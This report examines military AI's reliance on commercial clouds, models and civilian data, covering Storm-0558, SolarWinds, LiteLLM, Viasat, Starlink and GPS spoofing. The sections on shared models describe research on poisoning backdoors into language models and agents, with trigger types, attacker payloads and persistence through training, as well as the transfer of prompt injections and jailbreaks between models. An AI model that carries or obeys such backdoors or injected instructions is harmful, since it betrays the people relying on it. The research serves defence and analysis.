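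The key should still have opened only consumer mailboxes. But at customers' request, Microsoft had created a single place where software could look up the valid keys for both consumer and business accounts. It had not adequately updated the code that distinguished the two kinds of key, so its business email accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. With this flaw, the key gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

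The intruders used only a small part of that access. They read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. Microsoft also counted 503 affected personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists the State and Commerce departments and the House of Representatives as the US government victims, so this was not an attack on military AI. But an armed force whose cloud accepts a provider's tokens trusts that provider in the same way.

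The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft. It noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June, and the next day a rule its staff had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Because the forged tokens came from Microsoft's own key, only the company could identify most of the other victims.

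The shared key did make the repair quick. Almost immediately after Microsoft invalidated it, the intruders tried to regain access by phishing (sending deceptive messages). This suggests that the one change had shut them out of many accounts at once.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the intruders got the key, including that they had a quantum computer that could break its encryption, but had not found the answer by the time the board reported. It thinks an earlier intrusion probably led to this one but has produced no specific evidence. Storm-0558 had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and in 2021 the intruders used the device to get into Microsoft's corporate network.

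The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, partly because other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It also found that providers do not always disclose flaws in their infrastructure when customers have nothing to fix. An armed force comparing the risks of two clouds may therefore lack some of the most relevant information.

### Maintenance from China

A cloud provider's staff can have access that an outsider would have to steal. In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems.

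The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft responded by using "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances who worked on behalf of its engineers abroad. An engineer filed a request online, and an escort took the request and met the engineer by video call. The engineer then sent commands, which the escort copied into the Pentagon's system. Microsoft could therefore say that its engineers abroad had no direct access to the system, although they wrote the commands and the escort had to decide whether those commands were safe.

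Many escorts could not tell whether the engineers' work was malicious. One staffing company advertised the job from $18 an hour, requiring a security clearance but listing technical skills only as desirable. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not recognise a malicious script with an innocent name.

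The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, including material that directly supports military operations. The Pentagon later cleared the chatbots on GenAI.mil for Level 5 too, but Microsoft had stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon work by the time GenAI.mil launched.

Microsoft and several people who had built the system defended it. The company said it had an internal review process for requests, and a former vice president, Pradeep Nair, said audit logs and other safeguards kept the risk minimal. Erickson thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for Microsoft, argued that federal agencies already bought software without knowing the nationality of everyone who wrote it. The comparison is reasonable, but a software company can test a new version for weeks before release, whereas an escort had to judge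 commands during a call.

Crowley said Pentagon officials had suggested hiring US citizens to do the work. Microsoft rejected the idea because the extra labour would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. Part of the saving from a commercial cloud therefore came from using a global workforce that the Pentagon's rules excluded.

The arrangement is well documented, but nobody has publicly documented espionage or any other attack through it, and one might be hard to recognise. Chinese law gives officials broad power to collect data, and Jeremy Daum, a Yale specialist in the subject, told ProPublica that a citizen or company in China would find it difficult to refuse a direct request from the security services.

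In August 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon had sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", a milder step than a notice that can lead to the end of a contract. Hegseth also ordered an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code, ProPublica reported. Microsoft had said that it told the government about the escorts, but ProPublica obtained a security plan the company had submitted to the Pentagon that did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers.

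New Pentagon rules issued in September bar cloud companies from using staff in adversarial countries and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they give access to, according to ProPublica. Companies must also log who took part, where the engineer came from and which commands they ran. Engineers in other foreign countries may still do the work. The logs should help investigators after an incident, but the Pentagon still depends on the escort to stop a harmful command while the work is under way.

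### A cloud outage without an attacker

A shared platform can fail all its customers at once even if nobody attacks it. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region started an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. The messaging app Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites and apps went down, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*.

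The fault began in the system that publishes the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three copies of a second program apply them. AWS runs the copies independently, in separate locations, so the system keeps working if one fails. That night the copies interfered with each other, as AWS explains in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

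One copy was running unusually slowly. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had installed a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted outdated plans, including the old one that was now in use. This left DynamoDB's address record empty, and the automatic system could not repair it, so engineers had to intervene. Running more than one copy was meant to protect the service, but it made this failure possible.

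Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relies on DynamoDB to check in with each of them every few minutes. When the database came back after about two and a half hours, so many servers needed to re-register at once that their attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Launches of new machines did not fully recover until more than 11 hours after engineers had fixed the original fault.

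The outage also affected the tools customers would have used to respond. Some could not sign in to the AWS management console, including some trying to reach regions outside Northern Virginia. Some users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because Redshift relied on a system in Northern Virginia to check their accounts. The support centre mistakenly blocked users from opening or updating requests for help. Customers who had moved their data to another region could therefore still depend on Northern Virginia without knowing it.

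This was a common-cause failure like the one in the earlier comparison of shared and separate suppliers. AWS does not mention any military system in its account. A similar fault in a military cloud would probably leave many AI models running if they did not need the failed database. But a headquarters that needed more computing power in a crisis might be unable to get it. Contracts with several providers would help only if the headquarters had already set up a working copy of the application and its data on another cloud, with a login that did not depend on the first.

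## Shared AI models and software

An armed force that runs a company's model on its own computers still takes on the model's weaknesses. Some arise by accident during training, and attackers plant others deliberately. In *data poisoning*, an attacker places false or crafted examples in the data a model learns from. This can create a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour in a model or program that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is present. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the model behaves normally the rest of the time.

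### From web text to military model

Developers begin building a commercial language model with *pretraining*, in which they train it to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish text that the developer collects can influence the model at this step. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset typical of those used for pretraining.

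The developer then *fine-tunes* the model, training it further on a much smaller set of questions with good answers. Developers often get these examples from outside contractors, and a dishonest contractor could slip in bad answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this with 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, while it still refused nearly all of those without it.

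In the next step, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. A rater could secretly prefer the wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. Feedback training also seems to do little to remove an existing backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured one that worked on 92.0% of test prompts before this step and 91.3% after it.

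An armed force or its contractor may then fine-tune the model again on military data, such as intelligence reports. Far fewer people can access this data than can post on the web. But a backdoor that enters at this step, unlike one from pretraining, may not go through any later training that could weaken it. Some military users skip this step and use a company's chatbot more or less as it is.

Finally, someone installs the model on a server, where anyone with administrator access could replace it, as they could on a cloud platform. The change would last until someone restored the original files.

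### The case for separate military models

Armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from commercial models because so many unknown people can influence those models, according to Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and Whittaker works at Signal, which makes the messaging app.

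Under a rule of military engineering called *traceability*, engineers who build weapons or other safety-critical systems have to track and document everything that goes into development, so that they can show nobody has compromised any of it. Khlaaf and colleagues think commercial foundation models cannot meet this standard, because their developers cannot trace all the web text to its source, or all the human labour that went into sorting data and rating answers. A worker could have inserted a backdoor, or scored answers badly, deliberately or carelessly, and systems built on the model could inherit the flaw.

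They also doubt that an armed force could fix this afterwards. In their view, research has shown that attackers can always construct attacks that work on all existing foundation models and bypass any fine-tuning or safeguards a military adds. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are "not recommended for operational use cases".

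Khlaaf and colleagues concede that military-only models would still make errors, and that an adversary who could observe their outputs could still extract data from them. They recommend that governments assess whether models without commercial sources are feasible and more accurate.

Separate models would also need separate data. If a defence ministry trained its own model on the same web text as everyone else, the model would take in the same poisoned text. A small model for one task, such as recognising vehicles, is easier to train on data whose origin the ministry knows, but it could not replace a general-purpose assistant.

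The argument depends largely on how easily an outsider can plant a lasting weakness and how often an attack on one model works on others. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote before most of the relevant experiments were done.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

Earlier researchers studying pretraining assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text. Souly and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The main set-up at each size used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens.

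The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the *perplexity* of its output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

Planting 100 documents did not work, but 250 were enough at every model size, with rises of more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of the same data, the share in some earlier work, would have required an attacker to plant about 260 million tokens.

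The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended largely on the number of poisoned examples.

The experiment is weaker evidence about military systems than the small number might suggest. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless and which any user would notice at once. Even the largest model tested was small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the steps that turn a pretrained model into a finished product. In a separate test with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

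### What survives later training

Hu and colleagues poisoned web text to plant a backdoor in an *AI agent*, a model that carries out tasks over many steps using software tools and accounts. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models only on clean data to operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor still made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

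The backdoor still worked after all the clean training. In the largest model, it succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the harmful command even once, so the success rate for a single run is lower. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and their average score on standard tests after pretraining was within a point of the clean models'.

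The file path is the more worrying trigger for an armed force because the victim's own files supply it, so the attacker does not have to feed the model any input. An attacker could in principle choose a term that soldiers use and civilians rarely do, such as the designation of a weapon. The backdoor would then stay inactive in the commercial product and activate only in the military one. Hu and colleagues did not test this scenario.

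Poisoned documents that described the hidden rule in ordinary prose worked much better than ones that imitated a conversation with an AI (92.7% versus 3.2% with the file-path trigger). The prose documents are also harder to filter out, because they resemble other technical text.

The attack needed much more poisoned data than the gibberish experiment, about 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the training data. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-symbol trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. So 250 documents, which can make a model produce gibberish, are probably too few to make an agent reliably run an attacker's program.

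Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, success with the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite for text planted in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. In a model of 65 million parameters, the poison raised the preference from 55% to 74%, and about 40% of that effect remained after fine-tuning. In models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained. The results may differ because fine-tuning changes a model's general preferences but rarely affects a rule about one unusual trigger.

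An attacker could also skip the web and offer a finished model for others to build on. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put a backdoor into three existing code-writing models. Each model tried to send a file of passwords to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the material it was working on. At first the backdoor worked in every test. The researchers then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer might, by fine-tuning them on clean examples and applying *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. They also tried a strengthened backdoor, which the attacker had trained further before release so that it would last.

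| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. The strengthened version survived much better, even though the attacker never had the developer's training data. But the backdoored versions of the 30-billion-parameter model solved 5 to 7% of a standard set of software tasks, compared with 33.7% for the untouched model, so a developer who ran the same test would probably have rejected them.

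Other experiments also found that backdoors can partly survive fine-tuning. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) still worked about 40% of the time after researchers had fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The model was almost as accurate at sorting them as a clean one (91.55% against 91.68%), so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that typical backdoors lost 50 to 70% of their effect over several rounds of fine-tuning. However, methods that stop a model from forgetting old skills also tended to preserve the backdoor. An armed force that regularly updates its model with new intelligence would probably want to use such methods.

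Even a backdoor that rarely works may be too great a risk in a weapon. When the trigger appeared at the first opportunity in a task, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model worked in only 2 of 100 tests, but an attacker might be able to try many times. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that military AI should meet explicit limits on risk, as nuclear power does. They say governments have not yet agreed on comparable limits for AI. One early proposal for nuclear plants set an upper bound of about one death a year per 10,000 people.

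This research does not include a confirmed case of a poisoned model in military use. The experimenters made all the poisoned models themselves and did not examine any that armed forces use, and Khlaaf and colleagues base their argument on what attackers could do. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none exists, because a well-made backdoor gives no sign until its trigger appears, and an armed force that found one would have good reasons to keep it secret.

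### Attacks that work on several models

If models share a weakness, an attacker may be able to exploit it without altering any of them. The attacker finds an input that fools one model, then tries it on others. The attack is *transferable* if the input fools them too.

The largest of these experiments was a public competition in *prompt injection*, which is planting text in material an AI model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the model took a harmful action without revealing it to the user, or met similar conditions. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

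The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. An attacker who wants one text to work on many systems would therefore have the best chance by preparing it against the most resistant model available. One template, with small changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

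These figures probably overstate the danger outside the competition. The participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, which a real attacker usually cannot do, and they could adapt tricks that had worked on one model to another. Companies have also replaced many of the models since.

Computer-generated attacks seem to transfer between models less well than human-written ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised attacks on a small Qwen model and tried them on seven others. The attacks worked about 25 to 36% of the time within the Qwen family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

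A similar pattern appears in image analysis, which is closer to the work of a targeting system. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) studied models that compare two overhead images of the same place and label what has changed. Small alterations to the images fooled the model they were designed for 88% of the time, but other models only 4% of the time on average. The highest rate from one model to another was 27%, between two models that shared an *encoder*, the part that turns an image into a form the rest of the model can use. When alterations designed for the second of these models were tested on the first, the rate was 13%. The researchers altered the digital images directly, so an attacker would need to do the same or find a physical equivalent.

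Private fine-tuning may not protect a model from an attacker who can study the public model it was built from. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested *jailbreaks*, inputs that get around a model's safety training, against five private versions of each of several base models. Jailbreaks prepared with full access to the base model carried over to the private versions more often than those prepared without it. If an armed force fine-tunes an openly available model on secret data, an adversary can therefore develop jailbreaks on the original without access to the secret version.

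The results contradict the strongest claim in *Mind the Gap*, since many attacks fail outside the family of models they were designed for. But the results support a narrower version of its argument, because models built from the same base tend to share weaknesses. A military model built on a base that outsiders cannot study would be harder to attack in this way, at least until someone leaked the base.

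### The SolarWinds update

A company's ordinary software can spread a compromise, just as its models might. The best-known example is the SolarWinds intrusion, which came to light in 2020. SolarWinds, an American company, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks and that needs broad access to do so. The company had listed among its customers the Pentagon and all five branches that the US military then had.

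Intruders got into SolarWinds's network in 2019 and reached the system that builds its Orion software from source code. They added a backdoor during the build, so the code that the company's programmers worked on looked clean. SolarWinds then signed the software and released it in routine updates between March and June 2020. Customers' computers accepted the updates because the signature was genuine.

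SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed the update. The backdoor waited about two weeks before contacting the intruders, who then chose which networks to explore. In February 2021 the White House said they had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The victims included the Treasury, the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, and Microsoft. If these figures are right, the intruders pursued fewer than 1% of the customers they could have reached. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

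The intruders moved from Orion to other systems. In some networks they stole the key that signs login tokens and used it to get into cloud email, much as Storm-0558 did in 2023. FireEye, a security company, discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. By then the malicious update had been available for about nine months.

The intruders were after government and corporate secrets, and Orion was not an AI product. But an armed force also needs monitoring software for the servers that run its AI, and an intruder who controlled that software might be able to copy or replace the models.

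### Two compromises of LiteLLM

AI developers also rely on free software packages that other people maintain. One of the most popular, LiteLLM, lets a program use more than 100 AI models through a single interface, so it often handles the keys to several companies' services. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times in a typical week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public library of packages for the Python programming language.

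In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, using a publishing token they had obtained by compromising Trivy, a security scanner. The malicious versions copied passwords and other credentials from each computer that installed them. PyPI removed them after two hours and 32 minutes, by which time users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version.

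Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims, because automated systems may install the same package repeatedly. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

LiteLLM responded by rebuilding its release system with isolated environments and stronger security checks (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). On 21 October the new system nevertheless "built, signed and published" another malicious version, in LiteLLM's words. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this to a mistake in May, when the company accidentally published a master key to an internal tool that runs AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file containing the key, but they did not cancel the key itself (Martin, *Popular AI tool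 LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, 2026). In October an attacker used it to enter the tool and take a token that gave control over all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

Users downloaded this version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, according to the security company Wiz. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected, the company says.

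Removing a link can be more reliable than securing it. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of a package from the AI company Mistral and of more than 170 other packages. LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects directly to Mistral's service and had never installed the package.

Both LiteLLM attacks are documented, but their consequences for a military system are hypothetical. If a defence contractor had installed either compromised version on a computer used to develop a model, the attacker might have obtained credentials for the cloud storage that held the model. The attacker could then have poisoned the data for the last round of fine-tuning, or altered the finished model files, with little or no later training to undo the damage.

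## Civilian communications and data used by military AI

Military AI often receives its data over civilian networks, and some of the data is itself civilian. An attacker can cut or enter such a network, usually by breaking into the company that runs it. They can also falsify the data before it reaches the military. For example, they can broadcast a false position for a ship without breaking into any system. A false broadcast can mislead a model that is working as its developers intended, whereas data poisoning changes what a model learns in training.

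### The Viasat attack

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband internet across Europe. The American company Viasat completed its purchase of the satellite in April 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of Viasat's former partner Eutelsat, still ran the ground network for Viasat. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, intruders disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems. Viasat published its account of the attack five weeks later in *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022).

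The intruders got in through a VPN appliance, a device that lets authorised staff connect to an internal network remotely. A mistake in its configuration gave them access to the part of the network reserved for management. From there they moved to the segment that staff used to operate the satellite service. The modems accepted commands from this segment, so anyone who controlled the segment could control the modems.

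At about 03:02 UTC, several modems in Ukraine began to flood the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. Staff worked to force them off the network, but others took their place over the next several hours. The number of connected modems also slowly fell. Then, from about 04:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe disconnected within 45 minutes.

The intruders had sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, leaving them unable to connect. Viasat found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the modems' software or with the system that updates it, so checking the software's signature would not have helped.

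A factory reset could fully restore a disabled modem. Viasat repaired some modems over the air but judged it quicker to replace many of the others, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones to distributors. Viasat does not say exactly how many modems were disabled. It says the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, so most of the victims were outside the country at war.

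Outside researchers largely support this account. Aerospace America reports that a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher in Spain who examined one of the attacked modems, agree that the intruders entered through the VPN appliance and moved from there to the management network. The European Union attributed the attack to Russia.

The outage also affected operators of wind turbines in Germany. The manufacturer Enercon used the satellite to monitor and control turbines remotely, and lost contact with thousands of them. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, despite a Reuters headline, cited in the encyclopedia article *Viasat hack*, that the outage "knocks out" the turbines. Nobody seems to have targeted the turbines, whereas hackers have attacked power companies directly.

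Accounts differ on how much the attack hurt Ukraine's armed forces. Viasat says the attack did not affect the government users it managed directly. But *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, Steinbrecher's entry in a collection of cases on cyber law, cites a Reuters report in which a Ukrainian official described a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. Both statements could be true. Viasat sold the consumer service through distributors and did not usually deal with the people who used it, so a Ukrainian unit with an ordinary modem would not have counted as a directly managed government user.

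The official, Victor Zhora, later played down the attack's effect, telling the journalist Kim Zetter in September 2022 that the military had relied mainly on land lines and used satellite links as a backup. If so, the attack did most harm where the land lines had also failed.

No public account mentions a military AI system that used KA-SAT. If a decision-support system had received reports through these modems, it would have lost input from every unit that depended on one. A commander might not have noticed immediately, because a map can keep showing each unit's last known position.

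### Dependence on Starlink

Ukraine's armed forces now rely heavily on SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink satellite internet service. According to Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, they use Starlink mostly for communications and data, and use Starshield, its more heavily encrypted military version, to control drones. Some of these drones ram Russian attack drones in the air, and others strike depots and command posts up to 200 km behind the front line.

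In October 2026, Ukrainian drones on Starshield began to lose contact with their operators when they flew faster than about 160 km/h. Zoria (2026) reports in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* that this speed cap first lasted ten days and was back by 12 November. Some of Ukraine's most-used drones could then fly at only half their previous speed.

The slower interceptors cannot catch Russia's jet-powered drones. Ukraine's prime minister said in mid-November that Russia was on track to launch up to 6,500 of them that month, 12 times as many as in August. President Volodymyr Zelensky blamed the speed limits for successful attacks on electrical substations.

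The cap has also disrupted Ukraine's own strikes. In *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, Myronyshena (2026) cites a military source who said that some missions had suffered extremely high drone losses and that commanders had cancelled others. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands an army corps, said, however, that the October restrictions had affected military operations only briefly and had done more harm to civilians.

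It is still unclear who imposed the cap. SpaceX head Elon Musk said on 24 October that the company had throttled Starlink in Ukraine, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026). PBS reported that Musk accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, and that an adviser to Zelensky disputed the accusation. Musk also said that the use of Starshield was a matter for the US government. In November, Zelensky said SpaceX had denied that any restrictions were in place and had blamed a technical issue.

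Zelensky does not believe the technical explanation, and the location of the problem gives some reason to doubt it. A senior member of the Ukrainian military told Myronyshena that the limits exist only over Russian-occupied territory, which would be odd for an accidental fault. However, Zelensky said the interceptors also lose contact along the front line (Kullab, 2026, *Zelenskyy says Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine's energy defenses ahead of winter*), so the limits may not match the occupied territory as closely as the officer suggested.

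Nobody has reported an intrusion into SpaceX's management network. But an intruder who reached it, as others reached Viasat's, might be able to set a speed limit for a whole region, as SpaceX can. Starshield's stronger encryption would not prevent this, because encryption keeps messages secret but does not guarantee that they arrive.

Other armed forces have had similar problems. When Russian forces lost access to Starlink in February 2026, they "lost their ability to control the field", according to a Ukrainian drone operator quoted in BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026). *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that a worldwide Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen of the US Navy's unmanned boats drifting off California for almost an hour. Internal Navy documents seen by Reuters describe this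 as one of several test disruptions linked to Starlink.

A boat or drone that could finish its task without an operator would be less affected by losing its communications link, which gives armed forces a reason to put more AI on board. Such a craft would depend more on its own sensors and on satellite navigation, which an attacker can falsify.

### Data that outsiders can falsify

A satellite navigation receiver, such as a GPS unit, works out its position from faint radio signals sent by satellites. *Jamming* drowns out these signals, so the receiver usually loses its position and the user notices. *Spoofing* replaces them with stronger counterfeit signals, so the receiver seems to work normally but gives the wrong position. Armed forces have encrypted signals for their own equipment, but they also use a great deal of data from ships, aircraft and phones that rely on civilian GPS signals,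 which are typically neither encrypted nor authenticated.

Ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course through the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio system for avoiding collisions. The International Maritime Organization requires it on all passenger ships and on other vessels above 300 gross tons. The position normally comes from GPS, so a ship with a spoofed receiver broadcasts a false position to nearby ships and to companies that collect and sell the data. Aircraft broadcast their positions through a similar system called ADS-B.

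Commercial satellite images are much harder to falsify than public online material. An outsider would have to break into the company that supplies the images or alter what the camera photographs, perhaps with a decoy, whereas anyone can post an old photograph online with a new caption. If a language model summarises online material for analysts, a post could also contain a prompt injection.

Citizens' phones are another source of data. Ukraine's ePPO app lets people who see a drone or missile point their phone at it and send a report to the air defences. Users sign in through the government's digital identity service, which makes it difficult for one person to send reports under many false identities, but honest users can still mistake one aircraft for another.

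In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément write that governance discussions have severely neglected military AI's dependence on data. They explain that data is normally cleaned to correct or remove errors and inconsistencies before an AI system uses it. Cleaning probably works better against accidental errors than against deception, because a careful forger produces consistent data.

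### Ships in the wrong place

Spoofing of ships' GPS receivers is common enough to measure. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) examined the broadcasts of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They predicted each ship's next position from its speed and heading, and flagged any report that was more than 5 km from the prediction, was on land, or implied a speed above 60 knots. They counted a spoofing episode as starting when at least 70% of a ship's reports in half an hour were flagged.

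Raymaker and colleagues found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, or about 0.7% of the total. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. To distinguish GPS spoofing from faulty equipment and dishonest crews, they looked for areas where several unrelated ships had episodes at the same time. They found 31 such areas, and at least 22 showed strong evidence of spoofing. Incident reports or other outside evidence supported 13 of the 22.

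In the Black Sea, between 902 and 2,297 ships reported false positions, depending on how strict the test was. Many seemed to sail in almost perfect circles. Near Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to be at an airport in Jordan, often when the fighting had intensified. Raymaker and colleagues think this was probably a side effect of air defences, so whoever sent the signals may not have been targeting ships. An intelligence system that reads ship positions would still have received the false data.

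False navigation data can have physical consequences. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after its navigation data had been falsified, and stayed there for more than five weeks. Its false track followed the same line of latitude, to the fifth decimal place, as false tracks other ships had broadcast in January, so the same source had probably been operating for months.

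These figures are a lower bound because the method misses shifts of less than 5 km, episodes shorter than half an hour and interference with a single ship. It would therefore tend to miss a careful attempt to deceive a navy, which might involve only one ship moving in a believable way. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a paper on a similar detection tool, points out that position reports cannot prove who was responsible. That tool flagged events around Amsterdam and Stockholm that may just be errors in the data.

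Some crews falsify the positions their ships broadcast. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 vessels under sanctions that were probably doing so. One of them, the tanker *Hyperion*, was sanctioned for carrying Russian oil and reported positions on land near Vladivostok. A crew could turn the transmitter off instead, but insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign. People in the harbour can see the ship, so the false position is meant for distant observers who rely on the data, including military intelligence.

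### Warships that were not there

False tracks can appear in ship-tracking data even when no real ship is involved. In *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that monitors activity at sea, describes first noticing sailing boats that shore stations had apparently detected hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although such stations normally have a range of about 60 miles. The boats came from a website that ran simulated races, and someone had fed their invented positions into a public ship-tracking site. Other data providers then received them along with the real traffic.

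In February 2021 nine Swedish naval vessels appeared to be on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch found a subtle pattern in the position messages and searched its worldwide database for it. Between August 2020 and July 2021, nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, had track segments with the same pattern. It compared 15 of them with satellite images taken at the same time, and in every case the images showed no ship at the reported position.

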